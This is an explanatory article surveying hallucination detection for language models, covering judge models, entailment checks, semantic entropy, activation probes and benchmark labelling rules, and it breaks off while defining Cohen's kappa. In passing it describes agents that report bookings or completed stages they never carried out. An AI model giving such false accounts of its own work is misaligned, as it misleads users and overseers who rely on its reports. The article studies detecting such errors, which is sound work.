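# How well hallucination detectors perform across document types and kinds of error

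## What a hallucination detector has to decide

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write fluent text that is false or has no basis in the material they were working from. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. A hallucination detector is any method that reports whether a model's output contains a hallucination and, in some cases, where it is. Developers use detectors to hold back bad answers, compare models, and find where an automated task went wrong. Many detectors, known as judge models, are themselves language models instructed to look for errors.

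The meaning of "hallucination" has widened over the years. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any statement that the original document did not support, even a true one. When models began answering questions without a source document, it came to cover false statements about the world. It now also covers the actions of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools.

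*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, describes the task in terms of an input, an output and the evidence available for checking. The evidence may be the answer's *source*, meaning a document that came with the question or passages from a search, or it may be general knowledge of the world as of some date. The evidence either supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.

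A detector's verdict can cover the whole output or only part of it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, give their judge models a practice sentence in which Albert Einstein, born in Germany in 1879, wins the 1925 Nobel Prize in Physics for general relativity. A detector that judges whole outputs marks the sentence as hallucinated. One that judges claims accepts the birth year and country but rejects the year of the prize and the reason for it. One that marks spans, the exact stretches of wrong text, picks out "1925" and "general relativity" (the right answers are 1921 and the photoelectric effect). A detector checking an agent's work can also judge each step. Verdicts on the parts can be combined into a verdict on the whole response, but as Belikova and Rykov point out, a verdict on the whole response doesn't identify the wrong spans.

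Some detectors may also answer "uncertain". In another practice example from Qiu and colleagues, an agent looks up a research paper, the tool finds nothing, and the agent tells the user which conference published it. The correct answer given is "uncertain", but a stricter reader would call the claim a hallucination because the agent had no basis for it.

### Three questions under one word

People call an output a hallucination when it makes a claim the source doesn't support, makes a false claim, or doesn't do what the user asked. An output can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

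Liu, Gangal and colleagues open with a case that separates the first two. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. A researcher who studies summaries might count it as a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not. If the model had answered "221B Baker Street", the passage would support the answer, but it would be false because no such person ever lived there.

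A claim can also fail the first question without contradicting anything. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) gives an example of a summary that contradicts its source by placing the origin of the Nile in central Africa's mountain ranges, when the passage places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. If the summary had added the river's length in kilometres, which the passage omits, that claim would be unsupported but might well be correct. The difference matters in testing because a short reference answer leaves out most of the true things a response could add. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) found automatic labelling methods counting such additions as errors.

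For the third question, Huang et al. have a user who asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" The model replies that the capital of France is Paris. Every fact in the reply is right, and the user still has no translation. This is a mistake of intent: the output omits, alters or invents part of what the user asked for. (The phrase concerns the user's intent. It does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.)

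Researchers usually sort these failures into errors of *factual correctness* and errors of *faithfulness*. An output is factually correct if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains, and faithful if it agrees with the source, the conversation or the user's request. Faithfulness therefore covers both the first and third questions.

Researchers disagree about whether mistakes of intent are hallucinations. Huang et al. count them, as do Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025). In *MIRAGE-Bench*, their set of tests for agents, an action is hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent can observe. Liu, Gangal and colleagues reserve the word for false beliefs about the world in which the model is operating. They say an agent that understands its situation but ignores the goal has made an instruction-following error, which needs different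 remedies. Their definition makes faults easier to diagnose, but it does little for the user left without a translation, and a detector that only compares facts with evidence will miss the reply about Paris.

### A flight to Paris

Qiu and colleagues include a short agent run in the instructions for their judge models. The agent has one tool, a flight search that takes an origin, a destination and a date. A user asks for a flight from London to Paris on May 20. The agent uses the tool to search for a flight from London to Berlin on that date. The tool returns a flight number, BA8472, and a price, 280. The agent tells the user it has found flight BA8472 from London to Paris on May 20 for $280.

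Suppose a detector checks the reply against the tool result, as it would check a summary against an article. The flight number and price match. The result contains no cities, so nothing in it conflicts with "from London to Paris", and a detector that flags only contradictions passes the reply. A stricter detector that flags every unsupported claim would flag the route, along with the date and the dollar sign, which are also missing from the result. But it would flag the same details in a correct run. If the agent had searched for Paris, the tool would still have returned only a flight number and a price, and the reply would still have named a route that the result lacks. A detector that has only the reply and the tool result cannot tell the correct run from the faulty one unless it looks up BA8472 in a timetable.

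Checking the reply against the request also misses the error, because the user wanted London to Paris on May 20 and the reply offers that. Checking the call against the tool's definition doesn't help either, since Berlin is an acceptable destination. Qiu and colleagues chose errors of this sort deliberately, because agent software often has rules that stop malformed calls, which makes the errors that get past those rules the risky ones.

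Comparing the request with the tool call exposes the error, because the request names Paris and the call names Berlin. Comparing the reply with the call also reveals a mismatch, but that comparison alone does not show which city is correct or that the error began with the call.

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026), a paper on producing training data for tool-using agents, makes the same comparison in the first item of its checklist for these agents. The item covers whether any call contains values that are neither given in the dialogue nor reasonably derivable from it. In the flight example, the user gave no year, but the agent could reasonably infer the 2025 in its call, unlike Berlin. A detector that merely matched words between request and call would therefore raise a false alarm on the date.

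A small change to the story isolates the third question. If the agent had reported a flight from London to *Berlin*, the reply would be true and the record of the run would support it. Only a comparison with the request would reveal the error. On the narrow definition, that report might contain no hallucination. The original run contains one on either definition, though people who use different definitions could disagree about whether it starts with the call or with the reply.

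### What an agent transcript contains

The record of a run like this is called an agent transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 693 human-labelled transcripts averaging 7.6 steps, breaks each step into a thought, an action and an observation. In the flight example, the action is the search for Berlin and the observation is the flight number and price. Along with the transcript, a detector usually gets the user's request and the tool definitions.

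A detector that checks an agent's final answer against the transcript has to consider where each part of the transcript came from. An article used as a source normally gets the benefit of the doubt throughout, but a transcript has several authors with different standing. The user is the authority on what the user wants, the tool definitions determine what the tools accept, and the tool results are the best evidence about the state of things outside the transcript. The agent's own earlier statements are not evidence, although they may make up much of the transcript, and a detector that treats them as evidence will count a claim as supported because the agent made it earlier. The user can also be wrong about things outside the transcript. Liu, Gangal and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The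 agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. In this case the detector should rely on the page, rather than the user's request, to determine which buttons exist.

The facts also change during a run. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to message several people about their passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tries to open Mark Johnson's conversation, but the click fails and the screen still shows Mike's. The agent carries on as if it had switched and sends Mark's password to Mike. To catch this, a detector has to check the action against the latest observation and disregard the agent's plan, which assumes the switch succeeded.

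Some of the facts a detector needs are not in the transcript. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but Anthropic notes that the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) has a separate category for agents that claim to have completed stages they never carried out. A detector with only the transcript can check whether the agent made a booking call and what the tool returned, but it cannot detect when the tool wrongly reported success.

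Finally, later steps inherit errors from earlier ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues show a run in which the first step mismatches three regions with their labels, X, Y and Z. The mistake passes into the parameters of a Python call and then into the final answer. The earliest step at which the error enters is the *root step*, which they identify by asking which correction would have made the final result right. In the flight example, replacing Berlin with Paris in the call repairs the run. Correcting only the last message would give the user an accurate report, but the flight would still be to the wrong city. Finding the root step is harder than detecting that a run has gone wrong, and even detection is unreliable. The best of the fourteen models that Qiu and colleagues tested misjudged more than a quarter of the English transcripts.

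### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector errs when it flags a sound output (a false alarm) or passes a hallucinated one (a miss). In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran several judge models on 2,675 answers that other models had written from supplied material. Of these, 943 contained claims that the material contradicted or did not support, and 1,732 did not. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for two of the judges, pplx (a cheap model that returns only a verdict and a probability) and gpt-6-sol (OpenAI's general-purpose model).

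| Judge | Hallucinated, flagged | Hallucinated, passed | Sound, flagged | Sound, passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pplx | 646 | 297 | 55 | 1,677 |
| gpt-6-sol | 887 | 56 | 498 | 1,234 |

The *miss rate* is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector passes. It is 31.5% (297 of 943) for pplx and 5.9% (56 of 943) for gpt-6-sol. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the detector flags. It is 3.2% (55 of 1,732) for pplx and 28.8% (498 of 1,732) for gpt-6-sol.

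*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the share of hallucinated outputs caught and the share of sound outputs passed. It is 82.7% for both pplx, which catches 68.5% and passes 96.8%, and gpt-6-sol, which catches 94.1% and passes 71.2%. Averaging the two shares avoids a problem with plain accuracy, which rewards a detector for choosing the more common label. A detector that passed every answer here would be right 64.7% of the time but catch no hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

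The two judges have equal scores but make very different errors, so which is better depends on the use. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 answers contain a hallucination and that each judge's error rates stay the same. Then gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of the 50 but raise about 273 false alarms, so roughly six of every seven flags would be wrong. About half of pplx's flags would be right, but it would miss 16 of the 50 hallucinations. A hospital that has a person review every flag might prefer gpt-6-sol, but that judge would be close to unusable for automatically blocking a chatbot's answers.

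Many detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is flagged. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. For example, if three hallucinated outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the hallucinated output scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

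With a threshold of 0.55, this detector misses one hallucination in three and raises no false alarms. At 0.3, it misses none but wrongly flags one of the two sound outputs. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so a good AUROC does not determine how a detector will behave at the threshold its operator picks.

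## How the main kinds of detector work

A detector can compare an answer with a source, compare it with other answers from the same model, or use the numbers a model computes while processing the text. Qiu and colleagues call a method reference-based if it checks an answer against outside evidence, and reference-free if it estimates reliability from the model itself. Reference-free methods detect signs of uncertainty in the model, but cannot establish whether a claim is true. Belikova and Rykov point out that consistency is only an indirect proxy for factual support.

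Methods that check an answer against a source differ mainly in how much text they compare at a time. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reprints an example from RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 answers that models wrote from supplied material, with the unsupported words marked by people. The model was given a passage explaining that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but it wrote that the third quartile splits off the highest 75%.

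### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second must be true if the first is. Researchers train it on pairs of texts labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neither". As a detector, it takes the source as the first text and the claim as the second. It should label the sentence about the highest 75% a contradiction of the quartile passage. If the answer had also named the person who invented quartiles, the model should label that claim "neither", whether or not the name was right. Many versions return only a support score, which does not separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones. SummaC (2022), AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024) are early examples that researchers still use for comparison.

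The method suits a single claim and a short passage. Long answers are harder, because a source entails a text only if it entails every part, so one false sentence in ten should change the verdict on the whole answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested a 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck on whole RAGTruth answers. Its AUROC was 0.663 over all the answers but only 0.490 to 0.605 within each type of task, which is close to guessing. Pooling the tasks raises the AUROC because some tasks produce many more hallucinations than others, and a detector gains credit just for giving answers from those tasks higher hallucination scores.

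### Pipelines that check one claim at a time

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) check long answers claim by claim. A language model first splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the third quartile". Some pipelines then drop opinions and other statements that can't be checked. For each remaining claim, the pipeline searches a document collection or the web for evidence, and a model assesses whether the evidence supports the claim. The pipeline then combines the results, often by calculating the share of claims that are supported.

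How an answer is split into claims affects its score. If an answer contains four claims and one is false, 75% of its claims are supported. If another splitter divides each of the three supported claims in two, six out of seven are supported, or 86%. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the detector, since a bad score can come from a badly extracted claim as well as from a bad verdict.

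These pipelines are also slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. The delay is impractical when a user is waiting for a reply, though acceptable for an overnight audit.

### Judge models

A judge model receives the source, the answer and written instructions, and generates a verdict. If instructed, it can also mark the wrong words, give a reason or write a correction. Unlike an entailment model, a judge can follow a rule such as "treat the tool results as evidence and ignore the agent's own summaries". Because it follows written instructions, its verdict also depends on how they are worded.

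Some judges return a score as well as a verdict. In an early method called P(True), a model is given a proposed answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True" as its next word. Rathmayr and colleagues similarly asked four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters whether any part of an answer lacked support, and recorded the probability of "Yes". AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. They used one untuned prompt, which may not have suited the model with the worst result, which was below chance. We also can't infer much from such small models about the strongest judges of 2026, such as gpt-6-sol, which missed few hallucinations in the test by Liu, Xue and colleagues. Developers can make judging cheaper by using small models that return only a verdict, or by sending only the doubtful cases to a larger model.

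### Classifiers that mark wrong words

A token classifier gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer a probability of being unsupported. LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski built in 2025, joins the source, question and answer into one input for an encoder, a model that reads text in both directions but doesn't generate it. It was trained to classify only the answer's tokens as "supported" or "hallucinated", with labels taken from RAGTruth's human annotations. When checking a new answer, it flags every answer token with a probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. On the quartile answer, it should flag "highest 75%".

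The larger of the system's two versions has 396 million parameters, and the system checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. It is fast because it is small and reads everything in a single pass. But it can only apply the distinctions in its training labels. The RAGTruth examples are also fairly short, averaging 801 tokens and running to at most 2,632.

A successor, described in *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026), uses a small generative model that writes out the unsupported strings, which a program then locates in the answer. It accepts up to 32,768 tokens. Its training data adds code, tool output and structured documents, in which the researchers planted errors so that they knew the exact position of each. In one example, a call to a software library contains an invented function name, and the label covers only that name.

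### Sampling several answers

Sampling methods ask a language model the same question several times and compare the answers, which can differ each time. The answers should agree in substance if the model has learned the relevant information, and vary if it hasn't.

SelfCheckGPT (2023) checks an answer against other answers from the same model. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure, the model gives a main answer at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable token, and then several more at temperature 1, where its choices are more random. A program splits the main answer into sentences and uses a tool such as an entailment model to compare each one with every extra answer. Sentences that the extra answers contradict get a high hallucination score.

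Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers to a question spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
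2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group.
3. Estimate the probability p(C) of each group C and compute H = -Σ p(C) ln p(C).

The original estimate adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each group. A simpler version uses the fraction of sampled answers in each group instead. It works about as well and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

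Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about a date: seven mean 1912, two mean 1913 and one means 1921. The groups have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = -(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80.

H ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten have different meanings. The operator chooses a threshold and treats questions with a higher H as risky.

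The 0.80 is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the user receives 1912 or 1921. SelfCheckGPT would score those two answers differently, because most of the other samples support 1912 and contradict 1921, but neither method determines which date is right.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service had launched, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put the two forms in separate groups, which raised the entropy and caused a false alarm.

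With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from exact wordings. The researchers withheld the passages that came with the questions, because with them the models made too few errors to study. The models therefore answered from memory, and the results don't show how well the method detects misread documents.

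For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. Like a claim pipeline, though, it needs many model calls and can run into problems when splitting the text into claims.

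#### Errors that every sample repeats

When all the samples contain the same error, they form one group with probability 1, so H = -1 × ln 1 = 0. A correct answer that the model always gives also scores 0. More samples don't help, because the method measures disagreement between samples. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from what the method is meant to detect.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 extra samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, and tested detectors separately on these errors and on varying ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors get the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so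 are rated more likely to be wrong.

The problem may grow as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues compared, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, among answers to which models gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Models can also make confident errors when they have the correct knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) includes wrong answers of this kind with high probability and low semantic entropy.

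Errors inside a long answer can escape detection in a related way. Once a model has written an invented detail, it continues as if that detail were given. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on inventions that directly followed another than on the first in the run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later inventions as first ones. A detector that relies on entropy is therefore more likely to flag the start of a run of errors than the rest of it.

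Much of the work since 2024 has aimed to reduce the computation that semantic entropy requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates it with Bayesian statistics, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier to predict it from a model's internal state, which avoids repeated sampling. Both methods still estimate semantic entropy, so neither is likely to catch an error that every sample repeats. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a different measure for cases where semantic entropy fails.

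### Probes on a model's activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, known as activations or a hidden state. In the models that Rathmayr and colleagues used, each list contains between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total to a probability:

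p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. For example, if the activations are 2 and -1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is -1, then the total is 3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights and constant using labelled examples and doesn't change the language model.

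Classifiers more complicated than linear probes seem to add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the difference in AUROC never exceeded 0.01. At the best layer in each case, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a collection of largely machine-written hallucinations, and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, explain the success of linear probes by showing that the average activations of hallucinated and sound answers differ along one direction. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Their linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.952, but on paired examples in a controlled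 setting, which should be easier than a mixed stream of real answers.

A probe can run before the answer begins or after the model has processed it, a distinction made in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026). Running it early lets a system stop a bad answer before it reaches the user, which may be a probe's main advantage in some settings. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older or small models. In every one above 410 million parameters, the model's output confidence beat probes, by as much as 0.157 in AUROC.

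#### Marking inventions as they appear

Obeso and colleagues used probes to mark invented names, dates and citations in long answers while the model was still writing. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training data by searching the web for each item. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's layers raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90.

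These results also help explain why output confidence did better in the study by Roy and colleagues. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. On long answers, entropy fell to 0.74 and the probe to 0.85. Probes may therefore be most useful on long text, but only with suitable training data. Those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers.

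At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the best version of the probe caught 72% of the invented items in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. If one item in ten were invented, fewer than half of the items it flagged would actually be invented. The labels are also imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues judged the probes too unreliable for production use.

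#### Using a different model as the observer

Ordinary probes need the activations of the model that wrote the answer, which companies with closed models don't provide. An observer probe instead reads the activations of a second, open model as it processes the source and the finished answer.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) read the observer model's activations at the last token of the answer, usually a full stop, in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of hallucinations caught. With Gemma-2 models as observers, F1 was 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. A probe trained on either set lost little accuracy when tested on the other. On stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, such as a bald man going for a haircut, F1 was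 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one.

The news results probably overstate how well the method works. OpenAI's models wrote the sound sentences and the hallucinated ones under different instructions, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could detect traces of those instructions. Testing across the two news collections doesn't remove this problem, because the same procedure produced the errors in both.

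Rathmayr and colleagues tested an observer on errors that models had made by themselves. They describe it as the first probe on a separate model, although O'Neill and colleagues had published theirs the year before. They averaged the activations of all the answer's tokens at a middle layer, rather than reading one token, and compressed the average to 512 numbers to keep the probe from memorising its 15,090 training answers. On the RAGTruth test answers, AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. Asking the same four models directly had given at most 0.728, so their activations contained information that their answers to this prompt did not reflect. Averaging the probe's score with that of the larger LettuceDetect model raised AUROC to 0.924, which suggests that the two detectors make partly different mistakes.

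The pooled figure somewhat overstates performance, for the same reason MiniCheck's does. The best probe averaged 0.859 over the three types of task. It did worst on summaries, and transfer to HaluEval was also uneven. The ranges below cover the four observers.

| Task | RAGTruth AUROC | HaluEval AUROC, without retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarization | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
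| Writing from structured data | 0.861–0.880 | not included |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |

RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the weak result on dialogue. It does contain summaries, so the drop on HaluEval's summaries shows that training on the same type of task is not enough. Testing on answers from a new model affected performance less than testing on a new dataset. Leaving one of the six answer-writing models out of training changed AUROC by about 0.02 at most, but all six dated from 2023, so a much newer model could have a larger effect.

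A second model can also help detect self-consistent errors, which the first model repeats in every sample. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, lower than on varying ones but far better than semantic entropy. Adding a probe on another model raised the range to 0.81 to 0.93. Different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

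A direction in a model's activations can predict hallucinations even if shifting the activations along it does not prevent them. O'Neill and colleagues raised a model's hallucination rate to 86% by pushing its activations along their probe's direction. Pushing them the other way left the rate at 35%, and 84% of the outputs were repetitive. Roy and colleagues tried this kind of correction in seven models, and it failed in all of them.

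### Where each method should fail

How these detectors work suggests how they should perform on harder material. Tests on long documents, agent runs and misread requests can confirm or refute the predictions below.

#### Longer sources

Entailment models and token classifiers have fixed input limits, so developers have to cut a long source or check the answer against one piece at a time. Cutting should cause false alarms when the support for a claim was in the missing part, and checking by piece should cause them when the support is spread across pieces. For example, if a report gives one year's revenue on page 3 and a later year's on page 80, neither page alone supports the claim that revenue doubled. A detector that keeps the best score from hundreds of pieces should also miss more errors, because it is more likely that one of the pieces resembles the claim without supporting it.

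Claim pipelines should work better when a single passage is enough to check each claim and the search finds that passage. They should do badly on claims about the whole document, such as "the report never mentions layoffs", because no single passage can prove them.

A judge with a large enough input window can read the whole source. Its likely mistake is missing an error, because one small conflict is harder to find among pages of matching material. Sampling methods don't compare the answer with the source. If a model overlooks the same paragraph in every sample, its answers will agree and the method won't detect the error.

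The probe from Rathmayr and colleagues accepts up to 4,096 tokens and cuts any excess from the end. The answer comes last in the input, so if the limit applies to the source and answer together, a long source could push the answer out. None of their test inputs was long enough for this to happen. Long answers pose a separate problem, because averaging across tokens weakens the signal from a local error. One wrong token has 5% of the weight in the average for a 20-token answer and 0.2% for a 500-token answer.

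#### Text mixed with tool output

An entailment model that receives only the tool results will probably raise false alarms like the one on the route in the flight example. If it receives the whole transcript, it will probably miss errors, because it has no instruction to discount the agent's own statements. A claim pipeline involves the same choice of input, and it may never examine a wrong tool call, since a call is not a sentence in the answer.

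Detectors can also raise false alarms on code, because a correct function name can look invented if its definition is outside the supplied excerpt. Kovács and colleagues had to add these definitions, along with documentation for external libraries, before a detector could tell real names from fabricated ones. Classifiers and probes trained on prose will therefore probably need both training examples of code and fuller sources.

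Judges will probably adapt best to agent transcripts, because their instructions can specify which parts of a transcript count as evidence. They still have to apply that rule at every step of a long run. Sampling will probably raise false alarms when an agent can do a task in several sound ways. For example, one run may look for hotels first and another for flights, though neither order is an error. Repeating a run may also repeat its effects, such as making a booking.

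#### A misread request

Entailment models and claim pipelines compare an answer only with a source, so they will probably pass a true answer to the wrong question, such as the reply about Paris to the user who wanted a translation. LettuceDetect also receives the question, but its training labels mark conflicts with the source, so training probably teaches it little about what the user wanted. Its 2026 successor will probably do somewhat better, because its labels for code include behaviour that nobody requested. Omissions will probably remain difficult for both classifiers to detect, because they mark words in the answer and a missing part has no words to mark. Claim pipelines will probably miss omissions too, because they check only the claims that the answer makes.

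Sampling should catch an occasional error more easily than one the model makes every time. Suppose an agent searches for Berlin in the run the user sees and for Paris in nine others. The entropy over all ten is only about 0.33, which might be too low to raise a flag, while a SelfCheckGPT-style comparison would flag Berlin because it disagrees with the other nine runs. If the wording of a request leads the model to misread it the same way every time, both methods should miss the error.

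The existing probes were trained on labels about facts and sources, so there is no clear reason they would detect a misread request. A judge has the information it needs if its input includes the request, but telling it to look for unsupported claims directs it to the wrong comparison. It should do better when told to compare the answer with the request, or when a separate step first lists the user's requirements and the judge then checks each one.

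## How labels and scoring rules change a detector's score

The figures in the previous section come from many different benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples together with a rule for scoring. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and that scores from different benchmarks are often not comparable. They write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

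S(d; B) = the average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over the examples in B, where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

Each example has an input x, a model's output y, the evidence E and a label ℓ that the benchmark treats as correct. The detector takes x, y and E and returns a result in its own format, such as a probability for every word. A conversion step Π puts that result into the format of the labels, which might be one verdict per answer. The scoring rule μ then compares the converted result with the label.

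Only d belongs to the detector, but everything else can also change its score. LettuceDetect, for example, flags words with a probability above 0.5. One tester might count an answer as flagged if it contains one flagged word, while another might require three. The second tester will report fewer false alarms and more misses for the same detector.

Belikova and Rykov compare benchmarks along three axes, one of which is provenance, or where the errors come from. RAGTruth contains natural errors, which models made while doing ordinary tasks. PsiloQA's errors come from models that answered questions without the passages they needed, which produced more errors but also more errors of one sort. In HaluEval, a model wrote hallucinated answers on purpose, so a detector can do well there by picking up habits of the writing procedure.

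A dataset's typology is the set of error types its labels distinguish. HaluEval has only two labels, hallucinated and not. RAGTruth separates contradictions from unsupported additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones. FaithBench, a set of summaries, has a label for benign hallucinations. When a dataset has only two labels, a detector that catches contradictions but misses unsupported additions can get the same score as one that does the reverse.

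Granularity is the unit that people label and testers score: a whole answer, a claim, a span or several of these at once.

### Two rules for labelling an answer

Many question-answering benchmarks pair each question with a short reference answer. A model answers the questions, and a program labels its answers by comparing them with the references. Valjakka and colleagues tested how well such labels agree with people. They first wrote out two rules that a labeller might be following, where a is the answer, R is the reference and 1 means "hallucinated":

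- Faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and false.

R ⊭ c means the reference does not give enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means it contradicts c. A verifiable claim states something specific, such as a name, date or number. One of their questions asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". The second answer below is shortened from one a model gave, and the others are illustrations.

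| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |
| I am not sure | 0 | 0 |

The rules disagree only on the second answer, which is correct and adds something true that the reference omits. Someone checking summaries of a contract may well want the faithfulness rule, because everything in the summary should come from the contract. That rule makes less sense when the reference is one word long and the aim is to count false answers.

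For the test, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300. An annotator labelled the 900 answers by the factual rule, looking up any claim the reference didn't settle. By these labels, 72.3% of the HotpotQA answers and about 30% of the others contained hallucinations.

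#### What kappa measures

A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e).

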